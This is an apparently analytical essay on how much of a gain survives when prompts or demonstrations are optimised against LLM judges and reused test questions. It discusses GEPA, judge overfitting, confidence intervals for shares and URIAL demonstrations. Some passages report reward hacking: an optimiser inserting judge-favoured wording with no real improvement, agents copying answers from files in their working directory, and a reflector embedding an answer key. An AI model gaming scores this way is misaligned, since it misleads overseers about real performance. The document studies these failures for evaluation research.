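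The near-zero result is imprecise. Elganayni and colleagues ran all their searches with one random seed, so each combination of judge and task model has only one prompt. If errors are independent or positively correlated between judges, the published standard errors imply that luck in the test questions adds an error of at most about half a point to each estimate of judge overfitting. The four estimates have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Most of that spread must come from something else, such as differences between task models or the path each search happened to take, and more test questions would not reduce it. If we treat the four task models as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for average judge overfitting runs from −3.1 to +3.3 points. This range includes both no overfitting and overfitting that makes up two-thirds of the average gain. With the same spread, reducing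 the standard error to half a point would take about 16 pairs of searches.

One judge, Qwen3-32B, was also a task model, so it judged its own answers in one of the four cases. In another, it judged those of a larger relative, Qwen3-235B. A constant preference for its own family would cancel when we subtract the baseline, but tuning could strengthen the features it prefers. The estimates show no clear pattern, averaging −0.7 points for the Qwen models and +0.9 for the gpt-oss models, with only two models in each group.

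The two judges could also share a bias. Elganayni and colleagues read the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new answers more methodical and legally plausible. All ten new answers were also longer than the old ones. If both judges reward length more than a lawyer would, all four gains are too large, but the estimator stays at zero.

### When one judge's scores move more

A share above 100% can occur when one judge's scores respond more strongly than the other's to the same improvement. Suppose two prompts are equally good, neither is overfitted, and every improvement moves judge A's scores twice as far as judge B's. Each prompt gains 8 points under A and 4 under B. The share is then 50% for the prompt selected with A and 200% for the one selected with B. The estimator correctly gives ½ × (8 + 4 − 4 − 8) = 0.

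Testing in only one direction can't separate overfitting from differences in how strongly judges respond to improvements. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned a prompt with judges from one company and rescored the result on 12 held-out tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. The gain was 0.069 under the original judges and 0.129 under Claude, a ratio of 187%. The paper reasonably concludes that the gain did not depend on the original judges' company. But the ratio doesn't show how much the prompt overfit, because a more responsive outside judge could give a larger gain even if part of the original gain came from overfitting. The paper lacks the reverse test, in which a prompt is tuned with Claude and scored by both Claude and the original judges.

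*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 both to guide its search and to score the final prompts, then had judges from other model families rescore stored answers. Because the answers were stored, differences between judges can't come from the model writing new ones. The method's lead over a rival, 0.18 points under Llama, stayed positive under every judge. However, both sets of prompts were tuned, so any overfitting common to both would cancel out. The result therefore supports the ranking of the two methods but doesn't show what share of either method's gain over the starting prompt survives.

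The estimator has a similar weakness when the two selected prompts differ in quality. Let A's scores rise by r(A) points for each unit of true improvement and B's by r(B), and let the two prompts improve true quality by q(A) and q(B). With no overfitting at all, the estimator gives:

½ × (r(A) − r(B)) × (q(A) − q(B))

This is zero if the judges are equally responsive or the prompts equally good, and otherwise it can be positive or negative. For Qwen3-235B, the prompt tuned on Qwen appears to be the better one and DeepSeek's scores moved more, so the expression is negative. That may explain part of the −2.6 point estimate. The estimate is odd because negative overfitting would mean that selecting a prompt with one judge lowered its score from that judge relative to its score from the other.

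Standardised units are a partial remedy. The developer divides each gain by the standard deviation of that judge's scores for the baseline answers, so a judge with widely spread scores doesn't count for more. Multiplying the standard errors that Elganayni and colleagues report by the square root of 2,541 gives standard deviations of 25 to 29 points for DeepSeek and 21 to 25 for Qwen. In standardised units, the eight shares range from 43% to 154%, which is narrower than before. Judge overfitting averages 0.015 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the average same-judge gain.

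The remedy is only partial because a judge's scores can spread widely for reasons unrelated to prompts. A judge whose scores differ more between easy and hard exam questions has a larger standard deviation, but it may not respond more to a better answer to the same question. Papers should therefore also report the raw gains so readers can try other scales.

### Confidence intervals for a share

A surviving share is one uncertain number divided by another. If the gain in the denominator could be close to zero, the share could be almost anything, and an ordinary plus-or-minus interval won't show this. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) compares the available methods for calculating an interval and recommends Fieller's 1940 method.

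Fieller's method tests every possible share s. If s is the true share, then the numerator minus s times the denominator should be zero apart from noise. The 95% interval contains every s that satisfies:

|N − s × D| ≤ 1.96 × √(Var(N) − 2s × Cov(N, D) + s² × Var(D))

N is the gain under the independent measure, and D is the gain it is divided by. The variances and covariance are those of the two estimated gains. The covariance matters because the same questions, and often the same answers, contribute to both estimates. With small samples, a slightly larger value from the t-distribution replaces 1.96.

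The lowest share in the law-exam study is 1.00 ÷ 2.79, or 36%. If we treat all the scores as independent, the published standard errors imply standard errors of about 0.55 points for the numerator and 0.68 for the denominator. Fieller's interval is then −3% to 96% for this share, and 143% to 229% for the highest share, 179%. The true intervals are probably narrower because scores on the same questions tend to be correlated. Neither interval includes the uncertainty from running each search only once.

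If the denominator is not significantly different from zero, Fieller's interval has no finite limits. In the same study, Elganayni and colleagues also tuned a prompt for Qwen3-32B on an ensemble of judges, taking the lowest score for each answer. The prompt raised the ensemble score by only 0.79 points, with a standard error of about 0.67 if the two scores are independent. It gained 0.99 points under Qwen and lost 0.78 under DeepSeek, so the shares are 125% and −99%. Neither share means much, because the ensemble gain may be zero. An infinite interval is correct here. Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large margin.

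Simpler methods work when the denominator is well away from zero. The delta method replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation, and the ordinary bootstrap recalculates the ratio on many random resamples of the data. Franz considers both acceptable if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value. The 36% share meets this condition, but the delta method's interval of −7% to 78% still ends well below Fieller's upper limit. Franz's simulations also favour a bootstrap devised by Hwang, which resamples the data but applies Fieller's test instead of recalculating the ratio. In the crossed design, each resample should draw whole questions with all their scores to preserve the covariance.

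Two common shortcuts are unreliable. One calculates a share for each question and averages the shares, so a few questions with almost no gain in the denominator can dominate the result. In Franz's simulations, this method was accurate in fewer cases with 500 observations than with 20. The other treats the denominator as exact, which usually makes the confidence interval too narrow. Reporting a share only when its interval is finite can also mislead, because the remaining intervals can contain the true share less often than their stated confidence level implies.

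### How often can the test questions be reused?

Reusing the test questions does little harm if the developer fixes all her prompts before she looks at any test scores. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's bound guarantees with probability 1 − δ that all k measured averages on n questions lie within this distance of their true values:

√(ln(2k ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

With 2,541 questions and 95% confidence, the distance is 2.7 points out of 100 for one prompt and 3.9 for fifty. It grows slowly with the number of prompts, k, because k appears only inside a logarithm.

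The bound no longer applies if later prompts depend on earlier test scores. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who reused test data in this way. They generated 10,000 random variables and random yes-or-no labels, so no classifier could do better than 50%. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training data and in the 10,000 test cases, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the same test cases was over 63%.

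Their solution, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that controls the developer's access to the test data. When she submits a candidate, it compares the candidate's average scores on her own data and on the test data. If the two are close, it returns only the score from her own data, so she learns almost nothing new about the test questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. Most candidates that don't overfit use none of the budget, so the number of permitted queries can grow exponentially with the number of test questions.

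The proven guarantee requires far more test questions than a typical benchmark has. For 50 queries, accuracy to within 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem's constants require about 5 million questions. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and chose looser settings that still prevented overfitting in their simulations.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler method for competition leaderboards. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a minimum step, and otherwise repeats the old score, so small lucky improvements reveal very little. A version with no settings to tune requires a new candidate to beat the previous best by more than the standard error of their question-by-question differences. The bounds below, which omit constant factors, show how the error depends on the number of submissions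 k and the number of questions n.

| Method | Error in the best reported score |
|---|---|
| Publishing every score, under a deliberate attack | At least √(k ÷ n) |
| The Ladder, whatever the developer submits | At most (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3) |
| Any method, in the worst case | At least √(log(k) ÷ n) |

The attack in the first row submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above average and takes a majority vote among them. The resulting answers score well on the leaderboard's test questions but no better than chance on others. Blum and Hardt found that, with 4,000 test labels, the attack badly distorted a leaderboard that published nearly exact scores, while the Ladder's error stayed small.

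Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a version with usable constants. The developer learns only whether each candidate beat the previous best, which is one bit of information. After the j-th improvement, the error is at most:

√(ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

N is the number of ways the first j improvements could have fallen among the permitted queries, and δ is the jth improvement's share of the allowed error probability. With 50 queries, up to seven improvements, 5,000 test cases and 95% confidence overall, the margin is 2.4 points for the first candidate and 4.7 after the seventh improvement. With LEXam's 2,541 test questions, the margins are 3.3 and 6.6 points. Elganayni and colleagues measured gains of 2.8 to 6.7 points with the same judge, so a developer who consulted that test set 50 times could guarantee little about a gain of this size. Reducing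 the margin after the seventh improvement to 1 point would take about 110,000 questions.

These are worst-case guarantees, and ordinary searches overfit much less. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks. With one-bit feedback, the agents matched or slightly beat their results with full scores on all eight. On the five classification tasks, measured accuracy differed from accuracy on fresh data by at most 1.9 points. The agents overfit seriously when they had direct access to the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

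*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer search of 200 rounds, each with up to eight proposed changes to a classifier. Keeping the best-scoring change in each round produced a true gain of 7.04 points, and the score on the 2,000 reused test cases overstated it by 0.43. About 94% of the measured gain survived on fresh cases, and 98% did when the search used 10,000 test cases. Individual decisions were less reliable than the total. Across 30 runs with the smaller test set, 75 of about 390 accepted changes brought no improvement on fresh cases. The paper's proposed method returns only an accept-or-reject decision and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. It accepted about a quarter as many changes, none of them false, and reached almost the same true gain of 7.02 points.

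Neither study scored its candidates with an LLM judge, and their methods protect against reuse of the questions but not of the judge.

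## How much survives when prompts are optimised against a judge?

An automatic prompt optimiser reuses the same questions and the same judge many times in a single search. In the best-documented case, about half of the gain measured during the search survived on fresh questions. The loss came mostly from picking the winning prompt on only 24 tasks. Fewer studies check whether gains come from exploiting the judge, but one production report describes a large gain that came entirely from the judge's bias towards certain wording.

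### How a prompt optimiser works

Most optimisers propose a change to a prompt, score the result and keep the change if the score goes up. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that several later studies use.

1. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates. At first the pool contains only the developer's own prompt.
2. Run the model with that prompt on a few training questions.
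3. Show the answers, the scores and any written comments from the scorer to a second model, the reflector, and ask it for a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same training questions, and discard it if the score has not improved.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on a separate set of validation questions.
6. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

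GEPA chooses which prompt to build on from those that do best on at least one validation question, rather than always using the current best prompt. This stops the search from endlessly refining one idea.

The winner's curse arises at the last step, when the optimiser picks the prompt with the highest validation score. Picking the highest score tends to inflate it, and a developer who reads only the optimiser's log sees that inflated score. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this by reporting scores on separate test questions. Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average test score by 9.6 points for the small model Qwen3 8B and by 12.2 points for GPT-4.1 Mini.

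### What small validation sets cost

Reusing questions can erase most of a gain even when no judge is involved. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran GEPA on tasks with a single correct answer, which a simple program could score. They gave it 16 validation questions and tested the winning prompt on 600 new ones. The tasks included TREC, in which the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they need; Banking77, in which it sorts bank customers' messages by purpose; and GSM8K, in which it solves school mathematics problems.

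| Task and starting point | Gain on validation questions | Gain on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, simple prompt | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77, simple prompt | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, simple prompt | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC, GEPA's own best prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77, GEPA's own best prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The surviving share was 49% in the first row and 6% in the second. It was also very low when the search started from a prompt that was already good, because there was little real improvement left to find. In a simpler optimisation loop that Hu and Tang tested on TREC and Banking77, the first rewrite produced at least 90% of the final gain. Most later rewrites made the prompt worse, but some still scored well on the few questions used to select them.

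With 256 validation questions, the two gains in the first three rows differed by at most 3 points. The larger set made GEPA's report more accurate but did not produce better prompts. Validating each candidate used 16 times as much of the same budget, so GEPA found only three candidates.

Other optimisers show smaller losses. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) ran their own optimiser for up to three rounds on five benchmarks, only one of which used an LLM judge. Across 17 edited prompts, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions, so 66% of the gain survived. Twelve of the edited prompts did better than the original on validation questions, but three of those twelve did worse than the original on test questions.

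Sometimes the whole gain is small enough to be luck. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested 36 prompts on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The best prompt raised accuracy by 0.019 on the group of comments with the lowest accuracy. If all the prompts had been equally good, the best of 36 would have appeared to gain 0.027 by chance.

### A research agent tested on new topics

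*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, by Elias Lumer and three colleagues, is the most thorough test of GEPA with LLM judges. The agent has a researcher, which searches a fixed collection of news articles, and an orchestrator, which plans the work and writes a report with citations. GEPA edited the system prompts of both.

Each report received a score from 0 to 1. A wrong answer scored zero. A right answer earned a weighted average of four checks on its citations:

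- whether the link exists in the collection
- whether the page is relevant
- whether the page supports the specific claim
- whether the references are numbered correctly

Small OpenAI models judged relevance and support, and the agent and the reflector were also OpenAI models.

Lumer and colleagues used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing, with no topic in more than one set. They ran the search three times with different random seeds.

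| Run | Validation gain | Test gain | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 39% |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 45% |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 76% |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.107 | 50% |

The test gains are well established, since all three confidence intervals exclude zero. The surviving share is much less certain because the validation gains were measured on few tasks. The published effect size for the first run implies that a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065.

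### Why half of the gain disappeared

Memorised answers may have contributed to the gain. Nearly half the words in the first run's winning prompt form an answer key, in which the reflector copied out training questions with their answers and sources. To check whether the key raised the score, Lumer and colleagues tested the prompt on the same 24 training questions. It scored 0.090 higher than the original prompt, close to its gain on new topics and far below its validation gain of 0.202. The share of correct answers stayed at 92%.

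They also wrote 96 new questions about the training articles. The prompt gained 0.071 on articles covered by the key and 0.154 on the others, so the key may even have reduced the gain.

A test on 24 questions is too noisy to settle the matter alone, but the task split is stronger evidence. The validation tasks share no topics with the training tasks, so an answer key to the training questions is very unlikely to have raised the validation score.

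Luck in a small sample is a better explanation. The original prompt answered 21 of the 24 validation tasks correctly, and the winning prompt answered all 24. Because a wrong answer scores zero, those three tasks account for roughly half of the 0.202 gain. On 200 of the test tasks, the share of correct answers rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%. The search produced six new prompts in that run. If they had all been equally good, the best would have appeared to gain about 0.06 to 0.08 through luck. The average gap between validation and test gains was 0.106.

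Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to both a noisy judge and a small sample, but their data give little support for the first cause. In a separate experiment, they averaged three judge scores for each answer, which should have shrunk the gap if noise was an important cause. The gap was 0.049, compared with 0.043 with one score per answer. They did only two runs per setting, so they could have missed a modest effect. But Hu and Tang's results show that a small validation set can cause losses this large without any judge.

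### What the reflector needs to know

The same experiment tested how much the written feedback matters. The reflector normally receives separate comments on each check, for example that a link is dead or a page doesn't support the claim. With these comments, the average score on 120 held-out tasks rose by 0.075. When Lumer and colleagues gave the reflector only a total score, the held-out average fell by 0.021, even though the validation score had risen by 0.040. They call detailed feedback the "causal ingredient" in gains that carry over to new topics.

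The negative result comes from one of the two searches that used a single score. That search found a prompt that did worse on the held-out tasks, by about 0.04 judging from the average, with a standard error of roughly 0.03. The other search found no improvement. A single score therefore seems to have helped less than detailed comments, but it may not have done harm.

Lumer and colleagues also tested whether a developer could get the same gain without a search. They removed the memorised answers from the winning prompt and kept its general rules, such as putting the answer first, attaching one claim to each citation and checking that the page supports the claim. On 100 held-out tasks, this "hand-written" recipe gained 0.047 and the full prompt gained 0.083, so the recipe recovered about 57% of the improvement. That percentage is very rough, because the confidence interval for the recipe's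 gain runs from −0.011 to 0.106. The rules also came from the search, so the result doesn't show that a person would have thought of them without it.

### Would another judge or a person see the gain?

The 50% surviving share accounts for question reuse but not for judge reuse, because the judges that guided the search also scored the 500 test tasks. Lumer and colleagues ran two small checks on the judges.

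First, Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 12 test tasks, and its scores showed a larger gain than the original judges' scores did (0.129 against 0.069). A gain measured on 12 tasks has a standard error of about 0.09, so neither figure is clearly different from zero. The check gives no sign that the original judges inflated the gain, but a check this small could easily have missed inflation.

Second, one author labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. The comparison used 45 pairs for each question. The author and the judge agreed 80% of the time on whether a source supported the claim. In seven of the nine disagreements, the judge was too lenient and accepted an on-topic source that didn't support the claim. They agreed 78% of the time on relevance, and the judge was stricter in all ten disagreements.

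Leniency would inflate the gain only if the new prompt produced more of these near-misses than the old one. The study doesn't report agreement separately for the two prompts, so it can't show how much of the gain a person would see.

The check on links is the best evidence that the judges did not create the whole gain, because it involves no judgment and tests only whether a link exists in the collection. On 200 test tasks, the average score for working links rose from 0.83 to 0.91, about as much as the scores for relevance and support did.

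### Rescoring stored answers with other judges

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, by Yuanchen Wu and colleagues, is a larger test of the judge. The optimiser has no answer key. It runs two prompts on the same question, and Llama 3.3 picks the better answer. The optimiser focuses these comparisons on promising prompts and on pairs whose ranking is still uncertain. It periodically rewrites the leading prompts and drops the weakest, then returns the prompt that beats the most others.

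For the rescoring mentioned in the previous section, Wu and colleagues took ten of the optimiser's prompts and ten from SPO, a competing method that also uses an LLM judge. Llama 3.3 and four judges from other model families scored the stored answers from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. The questions were all of one type from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries.

| Judge | Prompt Duel Optimizer | SPO | Margin |
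|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The four outside judges give an average margin of 0.15, or 83% of the original. The newest judge gives a margin of only 0.09, or 50% of the original, which is not much larger than the uncertainty of 0.06 on each of the two averages. Both sets of prompts were tuned, so these percentages don't measure how much of the gain survives tuning.

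The reference answers probably made the judges agree more. A judge that compares an answer with a known solution is less likely to reward style, so the result may not extend to tasks such as creative writing, where no reference exists.

Wu and colleagues also asked ten student volunteers to compare answers from the two methods without knowing which was which. On average, 87% of the volunteers preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher. The test used only 20 questions, five from each of four types, all ones where Llama had scored the two answers differently. It supports Llama's choices on those questions but doesn't measure how often people prefer the new method's answers overall.

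Some of the paper's other tests used puzzles with known answers, so the final score did not depend on a judge. On a geometry task, the model answered 43.4% of questions correctly with no special prompt and 59.8% with the prompt Llama chose. When Wu and colleagues used the correct answers to choose from the same candidates, accuracy reached 71.2%. The 16.4-point gain from Llama's choice was real, but it would have been 11.4 points larger without Llama's mistakes. When two prompts gave different answers to a geometry question, Llama picked the correct one only 59% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

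### A gain that was only wording

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a much worse outcome. Wahi ran prompt optimisers in production for several months, mainly on the review of contracts and other legal documents. In one case, an LLM judge compared the agent's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain terms, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation included them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding the problems, so by that measure none of the gain survived.

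The numbers call for caution because Wahi is the only author, all the models came from one family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The systems are internal, so nobody else can repeat the tests. Wahi doesn't say how many cases the two percentages cover, and no test suite of the sizes listed in the report could produce both, so they may come from different sets of cases. The report is good evidence that an optimiser can do this, but it can't show how often it happens or how large the effect usually is.

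In the same report, optimisation on a suite of 100 contracts raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim about new cases. But the held-out gain amounts to only two cases, and the same kind of judge scored both groups. Wording that raised the judge's scores on the training cases would have raised them on the held-out cases too.

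Wahi also found that some agents raised their scores by copying from answer files stored in their working directory, rather than through the judge's preferences or luck with the questions. They scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% when the same system had no access to the files.

### Were the gains lost to the questions or to the judge?

Hu and Tang's losses came entirely from changing the questions, and the loss Lumer and colleagues measured probably did too, since the judges stayed the same. In Wahi's wording case, the loss came from changing the judge. Wu and colleagues found no clear loss from changing the judge, but they compared two tuned methods, which could have hidden one. In the law-exam study by Elganayni and colleagues, prompts gained on average about as much under the other judge as under the one they were optimised against.

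The number of validation questions explains much of the difference in how much gain was lost to overfitting those questions. Losses were severe with 16 or 24 questions and small with 256. More questions would not have helped in Wahi's case, because the judge's preference for certain terms applied to every question.

Whether a gain survives probably depends on how easily a prompt can satisfy the judge without doing the task. An agent can add a few expected terms to any explanation, but it has to find a suitable page before it can support a claim with a citation. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested an extreme case by running GEPA on deliberately flawed scores and telling the reflector to look for the flaws. The flawed score generally rose while performance on the intended task fell. The winning prompts usually described the exploit in plain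 language, and removing those passages recovered some of the lost performance. A developer can therefore catch some of these losses by reading the prompt, even without a second judge.

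## How much survives when demonstrations are chosen on a benchmark?

Reading the winning prompt helps less when it consists of demonstrations, because a worked example doesn't include an explanation of why it scored well, so a developer has to rely on tests. In the best-known case, demonstrations chosen on MT-Bench clearly improved MT-Bench scores, but the gains on a second benchmark were too small to distinguish from chance. The two benchmarks' judges were also closely related.

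### In-context alignment and URIAL

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict the next word of ordinary text. If someone asks it a question, it may repeat the question or make up more questions. If the prompt begins with a few questions and good answers, the model tends to answer the next question in the same way. Researchers call this in-context alignment, and it needs no further training.

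The usual starting point is URIAL, a prompt that Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. The 671-word prompt contains short general instructions and three hand-written demonstrations. The answers in the demonstrations imitate the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with a friendly opening, numbered points where they fit and a short closing summary.

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 instructions they collected from existing datasets. GPT-4 scored 800 answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the other 200 on safety. The base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while Mistral's own fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, and its fine-tuned version averaged 4.67. Mistral 7B averaged 4.64 with a different set of three demonstrations,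 so the result did not depend on one particular set.

Human raters compared URIAL with the fine-tuned model on 100 sampled instructions and called 71% of the Mistral comparisons and 75% of the Llama comparisons a tie. When they had a preference, they chose URIAL about twice as often.

The ranking reversed in a later study that used a newer judge. In *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on the same benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and left out safety. URIAL scored 0.10 points below the fine-tuned models for both Mistral and Llama. In the scores that Lin and colleagues published for the same five qualities, URIAL was ahead by 0.20 points for Mistral and 0.10 for Llama. The judge may not be the only cause, because the two studies also gave the fine-tuned models different system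 prompts.

### A search for better demonstrations

URIAL's demonstrations came from human judgment about style. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used a judge's scores to add more in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, which first appeared in May 2024. The revised version describes this search:

1. Draw 100 examples at random from SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4 Turbo.
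2. Add each example to URIAL's three demonstrations, which makes 100 candidate prompts.
3. Have the base model answer the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench with each prompt, and have GPT-4 Turbo score the answers from 1 to 10.
4. Keep the example with the highest average score.
5. Drop the candidates that scored below a threshold, then repeat the search for a fifth and a sixth demonstration.

Zhao and colleagues then scored the chosen prompts with GPT-4, the usual MT-Bench judge. They had used GPT-4 Turbo for the search to save time and money and to reduce overfitting to the reported score. They also ran the prompts on AlpacaEval 2.0, which they had not used in the search. The table gives MT-Bench scores for the opening questions and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

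| Prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B v0.2, AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 8.22% | 6.95 | 7.28% |
| URIAL + 1 chosen | 7.52 | 7.53% | 7.61 | 8.61% |
| URIAL + 2 chosen | 7.47 | 7.78% | 7.77 | 8.16% |
| URIAL + 3 chosen | 7.43 | 8.55% | 7.81 | 8.19% |

All six searched prompts beat URIAL on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, Llama gained about a point, while Mistral scored below its starting point with one or two added demonstrations and 0.33 points above it with three. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the prompt "does not completely overfit to the MT-Bench score", although they acknowledge the AlpacaEval gains are less consistent.

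### Are the AlpacaEval gains larger than chance?

The standard error of an 8% win rate on 805 questions is roughly:

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 805) = 0.0096, or about 1 percentage point

This approximation treats every comparison as a plain win or loss and ignores the length correction. A gain is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is about 1.35 points if their errors are independent. It is probably smaller, because both prompts are tested on the same questions.

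None of the six changes on AlpacaEval is clearly larger than this. Llama's 0.91-point gain with three added demonstrations equals about seven extra wins in 805 comparisons, and Mistral's 0.33-point gain equals about three. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's gain runs from −1.7 to 3.5 points.

Zhao and colleagues call Llama's largest gain, 1.33 points with one added demonstration, significant. It would pass the usual 5% test only if results under the two prompts were correlated at about 0.75 or higher across questions. Their paper gives no standard errors for these win rates, although AlpacaEval's software calculates them (*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, 2024). Choosing the best of three prompts by AlpacaEval score is also a small selection step that favours lucky results.

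The data therefore don't establish that any of the gain survived on new questions, but they don't rule out a useful improvement. Even with more precise data, an estimate of the share of the gain that survived would mean little, because the MT-Bench gain is in points on a ten-point scale and the AlpacaEval gain is in wins against GPT-4 Turbo.

Luck could also account for much of the gain on MT-Bench. Suppose a prompt's score on a single question varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for reasons that wouldn't carry over to other questions. Its average over 80 questions would then have a standard deviation of 0.17, and the best of 100 equally good prompts would score about 0.42 above the group's average by chance. The 1.5 is an assumption, but the actual gains from the first added demonstration were only 0.52 and 0.66.

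The benefit of using demonstrations at all is much clearer. Mistral's AlpacaEval win rate was 2.9% without demonstrations and 8.2% with URIAL, a difference of more than four standard errors.

### Did the second benchmark change the judge?

The second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, has new questions and a new scoring format, but its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is the same kind that guided the search.

| Stage | Questions | Judge |
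|---|---|---|
| Search | MT-Bench | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Reported score | MT-Bench | GPT-4 |
| Transfer test | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo |

Rescoring with GPT-4 was only a weak check. GPT-4 comes from the same company as the judge used in the search, so rescoring could not reveal a preference that OpenAI's models share. It also reused the same 80 questions, and the base model answered them without randomness, so an answer that happened to turn out well during the search would turn out well again.

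Such a preference is plausible here because GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the candidate demonstrations. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) repeats a warning from AlpacaEval's makers that length-controlled win rates may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs. Demonstrations also encourage a model to imitate the answers they contain, although they don't change its weights.

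### Random demonstrations did as well or better

Zhao and colleagues also tested demonstrations drawn at random from SkillMix. With three of these demonstrations, the AlpacaEval win rate averaged 12.5% for Mistral and 11.6% for Llama over three runs. All the searched prompts scored between 7.5% and 8.6%.

The random prompts appear to have left out URIAL's own three demonstrations, so this is not a proper random-selection control. But replacing those three with random SkillMix examples raised the win rate by 4.3 points for both models, far more than the search did. The source of the demonstrations seems to have mattered more than using the judge to select among them. Some of that gain may reflect the judge's bias toward answers like its own, which can't be separated from better quality with these data.

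The first version of the study includes a closer comparison, again with Mistral 7B v0.2. Every prompt kept URIAL's demonstrations, and the added ones came from another dataset, Evol-Instruct.

| Added to URIAL | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.99 | 8.09% |
| 17 random | 7.22 | 8.43% |
| 37 random | 7.33 | 7.18% |
| 1 chosen | 7.46 | 7.91% |
| 2 chosen | 7.69 | 8.38% |
| 3 chosen | 7.68 | 9.22% |

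The chosen demonstrations did better than the random ones on MT-Bench, the benchmark used to choose them. On AlpacaEval, 17 random demonstrations did better than one or two chosen ones, but most of the differences are within a standard error. A true control would add one, two or three random demonstrations instead of 17 or 37. It would probably show some gain on MT-Bench, because most of the 100 candidates in the search improved the score when added as a fourth demonstration.

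Zhao and colleagues tested the demonstrations chosen for Mistral in this first search on two other base models. The three prompts had raised Mistral's MT-Bench score by an average of 0.62 points. On the same questions, they raised Llama 2 7B's by an average of 0.22 and lowered Mixtral 8x22B's by 0.04. Zhao and colleagues suggest that different models need different demonstrations. Luck would also produce this pattern, because a search can favour a prompt for a few good answers that only Mistral happened to give.

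### What the opening questions miss

The search left out MT-Bench's follow-up questions, on which base models with URIAL do much worse. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.99 on the opening questions and 5.55 on the follow-ups, while its fine-tuned version scored 8.06 and 7.21. Adding more random SkillMix demonstrations raised the opening-question score up to a point and lowered the follow-up score.

The likely cause is that all these demonstrations show a single question and answer. When Zhao and colleagues added three two-turn demonstrations to URIAL, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.43. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found that the method has limitations in multi-turn dialogue. A developer who chooses demonstrations by their scores on opening questions can't detect weak follow-up answers by testing more new opening questions.

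### Later work on judge-scored demonstrations

*RIDE*, by Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), is the closest later study. A base model answered 50 questions from just-eval-instruct with and without each candidate demonstration, and GPT-4o scored both sets of answers. The team took the 20 best candidates from each of two datasets, had GPT-4o rewrite them in styles that had scored well, and searched for the best combinations of three. The main test used the remaining questions in just-eval-instruct.

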